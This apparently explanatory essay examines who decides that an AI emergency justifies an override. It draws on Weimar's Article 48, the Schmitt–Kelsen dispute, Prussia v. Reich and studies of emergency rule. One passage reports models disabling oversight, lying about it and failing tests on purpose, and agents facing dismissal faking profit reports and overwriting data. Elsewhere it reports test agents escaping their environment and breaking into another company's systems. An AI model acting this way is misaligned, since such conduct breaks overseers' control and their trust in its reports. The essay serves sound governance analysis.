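# Who decides that an AI emergency exists: self-judging triggers for override powers

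## What a self-judging trigger is

Most emergency powers have a trigger, which is a condition that must be met before the holder of the power, a person or body, may use it. For example, a government may close a port if there is an epidemic, or call up reservists if there is an invasion. Usually somebody can contradict the holder sooner or later about whether the condition was met. A trigger is self-judging if the holder decides this for itself and nobody, or hardly anybody, can contradict it.

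In treaty law, Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, define a self-judging clause as a provision that lets a state escape an obligation based on its own subjective view of whether the grounds for escape exist. Constitutions can contain the same arrangement, and Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution is a famous example. An override power over AI is legal or contractual authority to halt, restrict or take over an AI system against its operator's wishes, and proposals for such powers raise the possibility of self-judging triggers again.

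### Four decisions in one power

An emergency power involves four decisions: who declares that an emergency exists, who acts on the declaration, who reviews both, and who ends the emergency. A law can divide these roles among several bodies or give all four to one minister. In an imaginary river province that divides them, the weather service declares a flood, the army evacuates the valley, a court hears the farmers' complaints, and the provincial assembly votes to end the emergency.

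Declaring an emergency is a legal act that takes effect only if the person declaring it has the authority to do so. On 2 December 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. This changed no law because, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president can formally declare one under the National Emergencies Act. Whoever makes the declaration also needs grounds for it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, separates the question of what evidence justifies a stop from the question of whose knowledge counts in weighing that evidence. A bystander can answer both for a jammed escalator, but for a chemical plant the law relies on certified experts and on thresholds in technical standards.

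Someone can hold an override power without operating the machine, as when a minister orders a shutdown and a company's engineers carry it out. With AI, the engineers may work for several companies, because in Perez's account the developer, the firm that deploys the system and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it.

Ending the emergency gets the least attention. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none gives a complete account of when a halted system may run again. Ending an emergency, like declaring one, requires a finding of fact. Somebody has to judge that the danger has passed, and a wrong judgement can bring it back. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting containment before anyone has dealt with the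 threat puts everyone back where they started. If a statute doesn't specify who decides that an emergency is over, a holder who alone decided that it had begun will probably make that decision alone too.

### Three degrees of self-judging

Small differences in wording determine who decides whether an emergency exists. Suppose a minister sees server logs that seem to show an AI model copying itself to outside machines, and she orders a shutdown. A week later, the logs turn out to have recorded a routine backup. Whether her order was lawful depends on the clause she acted under, and three invented clauses lead to different results.

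Suppose a minister may order a shutdown if a loss-of-control incident has occurred. Her power depends on whether an incident actually occurred, which a court can decide for itself. If there was none, she had no power to order the shutdown, however sensible her decision seemed at the time.

*If the minister determines that a loss-of-control incident has occurred, she may order a shutdown, and a court may review the determination.* Under this wording, the power to order a shutdown depends on the minister's finding. The court asks whether she followed the procedure and had evidence that could support that finding. A rumour would not be enough, but logs that competent engineers mistook for signs of an incident probably would be.

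A law might say, "If the minister considers that a loss-of-control incident has occurred, she may order a shutdown." The condition is the minister's opinion, so once she states that opinion, almost the only question left is whether she holds it honestly.

The clause about what the minister considers is fully self-judging, while the one about what she determines is self-judging to the extent that the court defers to her.

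Schill and Briese list "if the state determines" next to "if the state considers" and "in the state's opinion" as ways of making a clause self-judging, so a clause's effect depends little on which of these phrases it uses and mostly on the review attached to it. They also argue that a tribunal can still check good faith, even under an opinion clause. (They write about states before international tribunals, but they build the test by analogy with the way national courts control officials' discretion.) Leaving such phrases out altogether does make a difference. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that it could judge for itself whether a measure was necessary to protect a country's security interests, because the treaty spoke of "necessary" measures, not measures that a party "considers" necessary.

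An objective clause can still depend on the holder's judgement if its key term is vague. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* remarks that "serious and immediate danger", the test in a bill outline that three members of Congress published in November 2026, is a standard of judgement, not a measurement. Whatever the wording, only the minister's reading of the facts has any force until a court sits, and the system stays off in the meantime. Every trigger is therefore self-judging for a few hours or days, unless somebody else has to agree before the holder acts.

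### False alarms and missed alarms

A holder can be wrong by declaring an emergency when none exists (a false alarm), or by declaring a real one too late or not at all (a missed alarm).

Perez illustrates both errors with the red stop button on an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders went past him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once worried about the opposite error. It chose not to publicise its stop buttons because pranksters might press them, and a sudden stop can throw people down. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider whose clothing had caught in an escalator died. Both rescuers and pranksters are more likely to press a conspicuous button.

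The trade-off between false alarms and missed emergencies is general, because whoever declares an emergency relies on signs, some of which harmless events also produce. Suppose an AI company's monitoring flags unusual network traffic. Some flags come from agents that have stopped following their instructions, but most come from customers doing something new. An official who acts on every flag will catch the runaway agents but also halt many innocent customers. If she waits for three flags in an hour, she will halt fewer customers but let some runaway agents continue. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Better evidence can reduce both, but gathering it takes time, and waiting for it can mean missing a real emergency.

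### What an override does

An override of an AI system can be much milder than a full shutdown. The operator can slow the system by reducing its computing power or the rate at which it answers, disable a single capability, suspend particular users' accounts, or cut off all users. The operator can also stop inference, the process by which a trained model turns a request into an answer, or shut the system down and move whatever depended on it to a backup or an earlier version. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, includes all of these measures.

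There is one more way to control AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through tools such as email, browsers and payment accounts. Perez explains that the model inside an agent only emits requests, and an ordinary program executes them. Withdrawing that program's passwords and keys stops the action, whatever the model produces.

In practice, some of the listed options may not be available. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Shutdown also depends on where the system runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates it as relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centres, and as much harder once the system has spread to personal computers. An override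 does not undo earlier actions, so a halted agent leaves behind the tasks it has scheduled and the instructions it has sent.

### What loss of control means

The emergency is usually loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operator's direction and the operator cannot promptly bring it back. Definitions vary a good deal, so what a trigger covers depends on the definition it uses. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Gruetzemacher follows, reserves the term for cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The U.S. Congress bill would count any case, outside structured testing, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that rents extra computers for a purpose nobody gave it, and stops when its operator closes the account, would arguably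 meet the bill's definition but fall far short of the Safety Report's.

Gruetzemacher also separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, nothing is working against the operator, but many systems may interact too fast for anyone to supervise them. In an adversarial case, the system acts to defeat the people trying to stop it. The difference affects the choice of response and how far anyone can trust the evidence.

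### Why the AI trigger is hard to judge

Someone who has to declare an AI emergency is in a worse position than the rider beside the escalator, partly because the developer holds most of the evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which held the records that could identify the source, traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

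Perez describes the trigger for stopping agentic AI as "largely self-judged by the regulated firm". On his account, a company judges its own case before any official is involved. The public also has little information to go on. An index of thirty deployed agents, which Perez cites, found that the developers of twenty-five disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

Governments can also judge their own case. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reported that after disruptions at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN in November 2026, the Trump administration insisted that the incidents were not linked and pointed to an investigation by its own officials. That finding may well be right, but it came from the same executive branch that would have had to declare any emergency if the finding had been different.

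Gruetzemacher expects that some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. In one of Perez's scenarios, a trading agent sells off positions faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Slow events can be hard to declare as emergencies because there is no obvious moment to do so. For example, an ordinary assistant may drift away from its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which warrants a stop.

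One unusual difficulty is that the system under suspicion can affect the evidence. In experiments that Perez collects, models covertly disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when confronted, and models deliberately failed tests of dangerous capabilities that would have kept them from release. In one case study, financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports and overwrote the raw data. Perez cautions that the dilemmas were artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody has base rates from real use. The experiments show that a system can tamper with evidence, but not how often this will happen. An official whose logs show no problem still has to consider whether the system tampered with the evidence, which she would not have to do with a machine like an escalator.

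Four remedies take some of the judging away from the holder. Under independent certification, a body that does not hold the power decides whether the trigger is met. Judicial review lets a court examine, usually after the order, whether the trigger was met or the measure was lawful. A dual-key trigger blocks the power until two separate decision-makers agree that the trigger is met. An automatic indicator is a measured quantity that sets off the power, or a step towards it, when it crosses a value fixed in advance.

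## The Weimar dispute over who guards the constitution

Jurists in the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933, argued for years about whether the holder of the emergency power in Article 48 of the constitution should also decide whether the conditions for using it had been met. In 1932 a court had to rule on a real case.

### Article 48 and its one serious check

Article 48 gave the president two powers. If a German state failed in its duties under federal law, he could force it to comply, with the army if necessary. If public security and order were "seriously disturbed or endangered", he could take the measures needed to restore them and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and personal liberty.

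Article 48 has no phrase such as "if the president considers", so under its wording someone else could have checked whether order really was in danger. In practice hardly anyone could, partly because "public order" is vague and the Reichstag, the federal parliament, never passed the law meant to settle the details. The Staatsgerichtshof, a special tribunal for constitutional disputes, could hear disputes between the federal government and a state, but had no jurisdiction over those between the president and the Reichstag.

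The drafters relied on political checks instead. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign each decree, but this was a weak safeguard because the president appointed the chancellor and could dismiss him. The president also had to inform the Reichstag of any measure immediately, and the Reichstag's right to have the measure withdrawn was the only serious check.

Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the first president, used Article 48 136 times. In 1923 he sent troops into Saxony and Thuringia to remove Communists from the state governments. He also let his chancellor use the article against inflation, which most people would not call a threat to public order. Ebert acted with the agreement of his ministers and parliament, but a later president who lacked that agreement could still use the precedents.

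The Reichstag's power to revoke emergency decrees failed as a check in July 1930. After the Reichstag voted down Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's financial reforms, President Paul von Hindenburg put them into force by emergency decree. No president had enacted a rejected bill this way before. On 18 July the Reichstag voted by 236 to 221 to revoke the decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, under a different article of the constitution, and on 26 July, with no parliament sitting, he issued the measures again in a longer version. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

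The Reichstag had used its right correctly and lost anyway, because the man it was checking could send it home for up to sixty days. After that, the threat of dissolution was usually enough. Lars Vinx, in *The Guardian of the Constitution* (2015), an English edition of the main texts in the dispute, describes how the democratic parties tolerated Brüning. They would not legislate for him, but they would not bring him down and force new elections either. The figures for these years show decrees replacing legislation:

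| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws it passed | Emergency decrees under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

Hindenburg issued 109 decrees, fewer than Ebert's 136, but the count alone is a poor measure of abuse because a decree about one unruly district counts the same as one that rewrites the federal budget. The change in the number of laws the Reichstag passed is a better measure.

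By September 1932 the president's side no longer hid that it used dissolution to protect emergency decrees. Chancellor Franz von Papen obtained an order dissolving the Reichstag on the stated ground that it might demand the repeal of one.

### Schmitt's case for the president

Carl Schmitt, a conservative constitutional lawyer, made the most developed argument for leaving the judgement with the president. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "the exception" to mean a danger so extreme that ordinary law can't cope with it. Schmitt argued that nobody can describe such a danger in advance, so a constitution can at most specify who will act.

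Schmitt also argued that laws presuppose a normal situation in which people can follow them. A traffic code, for example, is useless in a city under bombardment. If the normal situation breaks down, somebody has to restore it. As Vinx explains, Schmitt believed that only a political power able to suspend the law altogether could do this, and such a power would have to judge for itself whether the breakdown had happened. Schmitt knew that Article 48 gave the Reichstag control over the president's measures, but he regarded this as a typical liberal attempt to avoid saying who was sovereign by dividing the decision among several bodies.

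Alves da Silva (2024) argues that Schmitt's writings of the 1920s partly anticipate the position of his 1931 book, *The Guardian of the Constitution*, which is mainly about courts. For Schmitt, a judge applies a rule with a settled meaning to past events. If the meaning of a constitutional provision is in doubt, whoever settles it is making constitutional law, and a court that does so is acting politically. Schmitt also objects that a court that waits for the facts acts too late to protect anything, while one that intervenes early with provisional orders is governing.

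Schmitt thought that the Reichstag was no better placed to guard the constitution, since organised parties and interest groups had divided it among themselves. He gave the role to the president, whom the whole German people elected. He borrowed the idea from Benjamin Constant, an early nineteenth-century French liberal, who had described the king as a neutral power that stood above ministers, deputies and judges and stepped in only when they clashed. The Marxist philosopher Karl Korsch opposed presidential rule, but in a review, *Carl Schmitt, The Guardian of the Constitution* (1932), he found real strength in Schmitt's attack on the liberal idea of a neutral state that stays out of economic and social conflict.

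Schmitt is right that a list of emergencies will always be incomplete. Lawmakers who write down flood, riot and epidemic will sooner or later face a run on the banks, so they need a general phrase, and somebody has to apply it. But that person need not be the one who then uses the power. A constitution could give the job to a committee of parliament or a panel of judges. Schmitt objects that dividing the decision is an evasion, because in a real conflict one body will prevail. July 1930 partly supports him, since the president and the Reichstag disagreed and the president prevailed. But he prevailed because the constitution also let him dissolve the Reichstag. Under a constitution without that power, the Reichstag might well have prevailed.

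His account of judging doesn't fit the German courts of his time. Since the 1880s, Prussian administrative judges had been reviewing police orders against almost the same words, "public peace, security and order". In 1882 they refused to enforce a Berlin police ordinance that limited the height of buildings near a war memorial, because preserving the view had nothing to do with averting danger. Even a vague standard clearly excludes some cases. His point that courts are slow is much stronger, and the later Prussian case confirmed it.

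The largest gap in Schmitt's theory is the case of a president who is himself the danger. Schmitt told the court in 1932 that the president's discretion had "certain boundaries", but on his theory nobody could hold the president to them. In a later chapter, *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, Vinx concludes that Schmitt's attempt to defend constitutionalism without judicial review failed, partly because a presidential guardian does not adequately protect individuals and minorities.

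Scholars still disagree about what Schmitt wanted. Beaud (2015), looking back on his own earlier book, rejects the picture of a misunderstood saviour of Weimar. He holds that Schmitt did all he could to keep the Nazis out of power but also wanted a "counter-constitution" in place of the republic's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* notes that his declared aim of defending the constitution is sometimes hard to tell apart from a call for a more authoritarian one. Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933. His aims and later conduct bear on how much to trust his assurance that the president was neutral, but they don't refute the argument from unforeseeable emergencies, which still has able defenders, among them the American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule.

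### Kelsen's reply

Hans Kelsen helped draft the Austrian constitution of 1920 and then served as a judge on the constitutional court it created. That court could strike down federal and state laws, a general power that no German court of the time had. Kelsen's *The nature and development of constitutional adjudication* (1929) described such a court as a legal means of keeping the state's acts lawful. When Schmitt attacked the idea, Kelsen answered with a long review, *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* (1931).

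Kelsen argued that a guardian of the constitution exists to prevent breaches of it, and that the people best able to commit a serious breach are those to whom the constitution gives power. In Germany that meant both the Reichstag and the president with his ministers, so the guardian had to be someone else. Kelsen thought that lawyers agreed on few principles of institutional design as fully as on the maxim that no one should judge his own cause.

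Kelsen argued that nineteenth-century lawyers had called the king the neutral guardian of the constitution in order to shield him from any outside check, although he was the person most likely to violate it. Schmitt, in his view, was now making the same claim about a president. Kelsen objected that Schmitt wrote as though only parliament could threaten the constitution, at a time when the urgent question in Germany was whether the president's own decrees under Article 48 were lawful. The president would be a party to any dispute over that question. Kelsen also denied that popular election made the president neutral, because political parties fight presidential elections, and a president who hopes to be re-elected depends on them more than a judge with a secure post does.

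Kelsen saw the same defect in other proposals. In an essay reprinted in *Jurisdição constitucional*, a Portuguese collection, he examined a draft that would have let the army intervene on its own initiative if circumstances beyond the civil authorities' control prevented them from calling on it. He observed that the military authorities themselves would naturally be the ones to establish that the civil authorities were unable to act.

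The other half of Kelsen's reply concerned the nature of judging. In his theory, as Vinx sets it out, the constitution authorises parliament to pass statutes, statutes authorise judges to decide cases, and whoever applies a higher rule has some freedom in making the lower one. For example, a judge applying a statute against reckless driving has to decide whether driving at seventy kilometres an hour in fog was reckless, because the statute doesn't specify. Parliament has far more freedom than the judge, but the difference is one of degree. Judging always involves some political choice, so Schmitt could not exclude courts from guarding the constitution merely because the work was political. Kelsen also pointed out that Schmitt had conceded, in the same book, that every judicial decision contains an element that no rule supplies.

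The maxim that no one should judge their own cause also has limits. It rules out one party as the final judge without settling who the final judge should be. It doesn't help in the first hours of an emergency, when no court is sitting and somebody has to act. A constitutional court also has interests of its own, since when it reviews the president it also rules on the extent of its own jurisdiction. Kelsen can reply that the court's interest is much smaller, because judges who uphold the takeover of a state don't get to run it afterwards, whereas the president's chancellor does.

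Kelsen's claim about judicial discretion is harder to assess because it helps both sides. If a judge who applies a vague clause is making a political choice, an elected president may fairly ask why the judge's choice should override his own. Kelsen advised drafting constitutional provisions precisely and keeping words like "justice" out of them, to leave judges less discretion. The phrase "public security and order" is vague, and no one has found a wording that is both precise and broad enough to cover unforeseen emergencies. Kelsen shows convincingly that judges have less reason than a president to misreport a danger, but he says little about how well they can estimate one.

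### *Prussia v. Reich*

A coalition under the Social Democrat Otto Braun governed Prussia, which had about three fifths of Germany's population and the country's largest police force. Shortly before the state election of April 1932, the coalition changed the rules so that only an absolute majority of the state parliament could install a successor. The coalition lost its majority in the election, but neither the Nazis nor anyone else could assemble one, so Braun's ministers stayed on as caretakers.

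Papen, who became federal chancellor in early June, wanted Nazi support for his government. He had the Reichstag dissolved and lifted the ban on the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force. Street fighting grew worse. On 17 July, after a Nazi march through Altona, a Prussian town next to Hamburg, clashes between Nazis, Communists and police killed eighteen people. On 20 July Papen cited the disorder as grounds for removing the Prussian ministers and took over their government as federal commissioner.

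Hindenburg signed the decree on 14 July, leaving the date blank, three days before the violence in Altona that Papen used to justify it. Vinx judges that the federal government was as responsible as the Prussian one for the breakdown of order, and that the real aim was to take Germany's largest state away from the Social Democrats. There was no sitting Reichstag to revoke the decree, because elections were not due until 31 July.

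In the *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932), Hindenburg relied on both powers in Article 48, one to act against a state that fails in its duties and the other to restore order. He never specified which duty Prussia had broken. According to the Taranaki Daily News' *Prussian Dictatorship* (1932), Papen told the ministers that they had failed to guarantee law and order, and that he would be commissioner until the new state parliament agreed on a prime minister. The takeover therefore began because of riots but would end with a parliamentary vote that had no necessary connection with them. Bavaria, Saxony, Hesse, Württemberg and Hamburg also had caretaker governments, and the federal government left them alone.

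Braun's ministers decided against resisting by force. The next day they sued in the Staatsgerichtshof in Leipzig and asked for an interim order stopping the commissioner. The court refused on 25 July because it did not want to prejudge its final decision, so Papen's appointees went on running Prussia for three months while the case was pending.

Many of the country's leading public lawyers took part in the October hearing. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that Hermann Badt, a senior Prussian official, would represent the ousted government. His colleague Arnold Brecht and the constitutional scholar Gerhard Anschütz argued on the same side. Hermann Heller represented the state parliament's Social Democrats. Bavaria and Baden joined the suit, fearing that they might be next, and Hans Nawiasky appeared for Bavaria. Schmitt, Erwin Jacobi and Carl Bilfinger represented the Reich. Kelsen took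 no part but later published a critique of the judgment.

Schmitt (1932) spent much of his closing speech in *Prussia contra Reich* on who was entitled to speak for Prussia. He argued that if the president had validly appointed a commissioner, the commissioner was now Prussia's government, and the dismissed ministers could appear in court only through a procedural fiction. On this view, using the power removed the people who would normally sue. He granted that the court was a guardian of the constitution, but only a judicial one. He held that the president was its political guardian and that installing a commissioner remained "his political decision".

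Schmitt also argued that centrally run parties can capture a state, and that the president may have to intervene to protect its autonomy. He said that if someone has made a fox the guardian of the henhouse, nobody can defend the fox by appealing to the independence of the garden. Heller interjected that Schmitt's argument about the parties was outrageous. Prussia's lawyers could just as well have compared the president's commissioner to the fox.

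The court ruled on 25 October 1932 that the dismissed ministers could represent Prussia in the case, so Schmitt lost on standing. It found no breach of duty by Prussia, which removed one of the decree's two grounds. The Reich won on the other ground, because the judges accepted that public security and order in Prussia were in danger and saw no abuse of the president's discretion. They held that he could temporarily give a commissioner the ministers' executive powers.

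They rejected the permanent parts of the takeover. The president could not permanently depose the ministers or absorb a state's whole government, and the ministers kept the right to represent Prussia before the state parliament and in the Reichsrat, the federal chamber of the states.

Newspapers reported confusion, and according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Prussian Cabinet* (1932), Prussia now had three governments side by side. Braun's cabinet met and resolved, as *Reich and Prussia* recorded, that it had the right and the duty to conduct business within the limits of the judgment, but it had no police or civil service with which to do so. The commissioners carried on as before, as Weimarer Republik's *October 1932* notes, and by November they had sidelined 69 ministerial officials with republican sympathies.

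Kelsen, as Vinx summarises him, thought the court had been too deferential, because the judges seemed to regard the decree as unconstitutional yet left its effects in place. One reason for their caution was that the constitution made the president responsible for carrying out the court's judgments, so Hindenburg would have had to enforce any order against himself. Schmitt, by contrast, thought the court should never have examined the substance of the decree.

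Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and Hermann Göring took over the Prussian police as a federal commissioner. In February, another decree under Article 48 stripped Braun's cabinet of the powers the court had left it. Joseph Goebbels joked that Papen had cleared out the republicans so thoroughly that the Nazis had nothing left to do. The Reichstag building burned on 27 February, and the next day Hindenburg suspended civil liberties across Germany, again by decree under Article 48. The Staatsgerichtshof had announced its last decisions a week earlier, though no law ever abolished it. In the summer of 1933 Schmitt published a retrospect on the year since Papen's takeover of Prussia. Its title in *Gesammelte Schriften 1933–1936* covers the period from 20 July 1932 to "the first German people's chancellor Adolf Hitler".

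### A bad trigger or a weak republic

It is tempting to conclude that a self-judging trigger destroyed German democracy. The evidence supports something narrower.

The alarm of July 1932 had a real basis. People were dying in the streets, and an honest outsider asked whether public order in Prussia was seriously endangered would probably have said yes. Papen used a true finding for a largely unrelated purpose. Even a better, independent judge of the trigger might have certified the danger and let the takeover go ahead. The limits that would have mattered were on what the commissioner could do and for how long, and the court ruled against the Reich on those points.

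The same judges considered both grounds of the decree in the same case. They could check the accusation that Prussia had broken its duties by asking which duty it had broken and when, and the Reich had no good answer. The claim about public order raised no such specific questions, and the judges accepted it. This suggests that a court will test a specific allegation more strictly than a general claim of danger. But this is only one case, and the evidence of violence was strong while the evidence of a breach was thin, so the judges may just have been following the evidence on both points.

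Some of what went wrong could happen in any country. Courts everywhere are reluctant to grant interim orders against a government that pleads an emergency, and three months is long enough to replace a civil service. A judgment is also weak if the losing side has to enforce it. The clearest example is the dissolution of the Reichstag in 1930, which required neither street violence nor a Nazi majority. The president held the emergency power and could dissolve the parliament that reviewed its use, and he did so on the day it voted against him. When West Germany's legislators added emergency provisions to the postwar constitution in 1968, they gave parliament, rather than the head of state, the power to determine that a state of defence exists.

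Other failures were particular to the republic, and we can learn very little about triggers from them. Ebert and Hindenburg had the same article, and the republic survived Ebert's use of it. After the election of July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together held a majority in the Reichstag, so parties that wanted to get rid of the constitution controlled the right to revoke decrees. Braun's government had lost its own majority and chose not to fight. *Guarding the Guardians*, a New Rambler review of Vinx's edition, points out that constitutions are words on paper and do nothing without people who enforce them. Kelsen came to a similar view. *The Origins of the Fragility of Interwar Democracies* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026) discusses a 1935 work in which he examined the weaknesses that let Europe's interwar democracies turn into party dictatorships.

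Austria provides a test of Kelsen's belief that a proper constitutional court would have handled the Prussian case better. It had such a court, designed largely by him, with the power to annul that the judges in Leipzig lacked. Kelsen lost his seat on it after a constitutional reform in 1929. In May 1933 the Austrian government, by then ruling by emergency decree, changed the court's membership rules so that it could no longer sit.

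## Why holders misjudge their own triggers, and the case for letting them judge

The takeover of Prussia shows that a holder can abuse a trigger he judges himself, but one case can't show how often this happens, or whether holders usually declare an emergency too early or too late. A simple calculation helps with the second question.

### A model of when to declare

The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An official thinks there is a probability p that a real emergency is under way. If she declares one and is wrong, the public suffers a harm F, such as stopped services and lost work. If she does nothing and the emergency is real, the public suffers a harm M. The expected harm is therefore (1 − p)F if she declares and pM if she does nothing. An impartial judge, who cares only about these two harms, declares when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is larger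 than F/(F+M).

Suppose a false alarm does 10 units of harm (F) and a missed emergency does 90 (M). The impartial judge then declares an emergency once its probability (p) passes 10%. About nine in ten of the alarms she raises close to that threshold will be false, but she is still right to raise them because a missed emergency does nine times as much harm. A record full of false alarms therefore doesn't prove abuse.

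A judge's personal stake changes her threshold for declaring an emergency. If she gains g from having the power, whether or not the emergency is real, declaring is worth g more to her, so her threshold falls. A personal loss of h from declaring raises it.

| Who judges | Declares when p exceeds | With F = 10 and M = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial judge | F/(F+M) | 10% |
| Holder who gains g = 5 from the power | (F−g)/(F+M) | 5% |
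| Holder who loses h = 40 by declaring | (F+h)/(F+M) | 50% |

If g is as large as F, the threshold is zero and the holder will declare an emergency on no evidence. Papen was close to this in 1932, since he had a signed decree before the riot he used to justify it. At the other extreme, if h is as large as M, the holder never declares.

A government will often gain from declaring an emergency, because it gets powers that it would otherwise have to ask parliament for. An AI developer is more likely to lose, because an emergency involving its own model means lost revenue, an investigation and perhaps lawsuits. Even a developer that doesn't fear embarrassment may wait too long if most of the harm would fall on other people. If it bears all of the loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the loss from a missed alarm, it will wait until p exceeds 10/19, or about 53%.

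These positions can reverse, because the direction of the bias depends on what the holder stands to gain or lose at the time. A government that has staked its reputation on the AI industry loses by declaring an emergency in it, and a developer might welcome a halt to a competitor's model. A legislature that gives the trigger to ministers because companies are slow could find the ministers slow for much the same reasons.

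In this example the reluctant developer does more damage than the eager government. At p = 7% the government declares an emergency and the impartial judge doesn't, which raises the expected public loss from 6.3 to 9.3. At p = 30% the developer does nothing, and the expected loss is 27 instead of the 7 it would have been with a declaration. That result depends on M being so much larger than F. If hospitals and payment systems ran on the model, a needless shutdown might be the worse error.

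The model also assumes that a correct declaration costs nothing, which is doubtful if emergency powers damage the country that uses them.

### What happens to democracies under emergency rule

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) examined sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They had explained their method for general readers in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They measured democracy using the V-Dem Institute's ratings from more than 3,000 country experts, which showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. They matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and controlled for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. Of the declines that coincided with an emergency, 86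 percent ended in the collapse of democracy.

The 75 percent is a relative increase. If four in a hundred democracies would erode without an emergency, seven in a hundred would erode under one.

A bigger difficulty is that emergencies don't happen at random. A country with an insurgency or an attempted coup is more likely to declare an emergency and also more likely to lose its democracy, even if the emergency powers do no harm. Controlling for income and inequality can't remove this problem, because rich and poor countries alike can have coups. Causation may also run backwards, since a leader who plans to dismantle democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency. In Turkey, President Erdoğan declared one after the failed coup of 2016, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. The powers clearly helped him, but nobody knows how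 much of this he would have done without them.

Lührmann and Rooney's first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker. That version put the increase at 59 percent, for the same number of democracies and the same years as the later version, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on how the data are analyzed. There are also rival explanations. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, considers three ways terrorism could weaken a democracy, and tentatively gives more weight to the growth of a repressive state and to populist politics than to emergency powers.

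Counting declarations also misses governments that rule by decree without declaring an emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, a series of presidential orders in India together amounted to this kind of rule.

### How constitutions build the trigger, and how governments use it

In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt score 351 past and present constitutions on six points. Three affect how hard it is to declare an emergency: who may declare it, who must approve, and which events count. The other three cover the powers the executive gets afterwards, such as the right to dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights or censor the press. This second group is a rough measure of g in the model.

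Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2017. The share that required another body to approve the declaration rose from 44 to 56 percent. In 2017 only 15 percent expressly barred dissolving the legislature during an emergency, the move Hindenburg used in 1930. Democracies and autocracies had the same average score, so a democracy's constitution does not necessarily restrain the holder.

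Governments declare emergencies more often where the rules make declaring easier, according to earlier research by Bjørnskov and Voigt that they summarise in *This time is different?* (2021). This could be because countries with frequent emergencies, such as yearly floods, sensibly make declarations easy. The pandemic allowed a better test because the virus reached nearly every country at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared an emergency over it. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that political incentives largely explain which governments did so, and that many used the pandemic as a pretext for curbing the press. The comparison is still imperfect because some countries had worse outbreaks or weaker hospitals than others.

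Some governments evaded the rules on emergency powers. Serbia banned gatherings of more than a hundred people, then argued that its parliament couldn't meet, and so avoided the parliamentary confirmation its constitution required. Argentina's president issued about fifty emergency decrees without declaring an emergency. If lawmakers tighten the trigger for one power, they also need to check which other powers the holder could use instead.

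In another study, *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) examined natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, because no government causes an earthquake to seize power. The more emergency powers the constitution gave the executive, the more people died, even after allowing for the number of people the disaster affected, though one would expect such powers to save lives. Human rights also suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters to expand their power.

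That may be true, but the randomness of earthquakes doesn't rule out other differences between countries with different constitutions. For example, builders may be more likely to ignore the safety code in countries that give their presidents sweeping powers. Earlier research doesn't settle the matter either. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite one study in which governments with emergency provisions in their constitutions were less repressive, and another in which tighter limits on the executive were associated with more abuses.

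Governments also break the rules outright. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or about one in seven. Unlawful declarations were more common in autocracies, and more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. They were also more common where a second chamber had to approve, perhaps because that requirement is one more rule to break. But whether a declaration was lawful doesn't show whether the emergency was real, since a president can skip a required vote during a real invasion or follow every procedure after inventing the danger.

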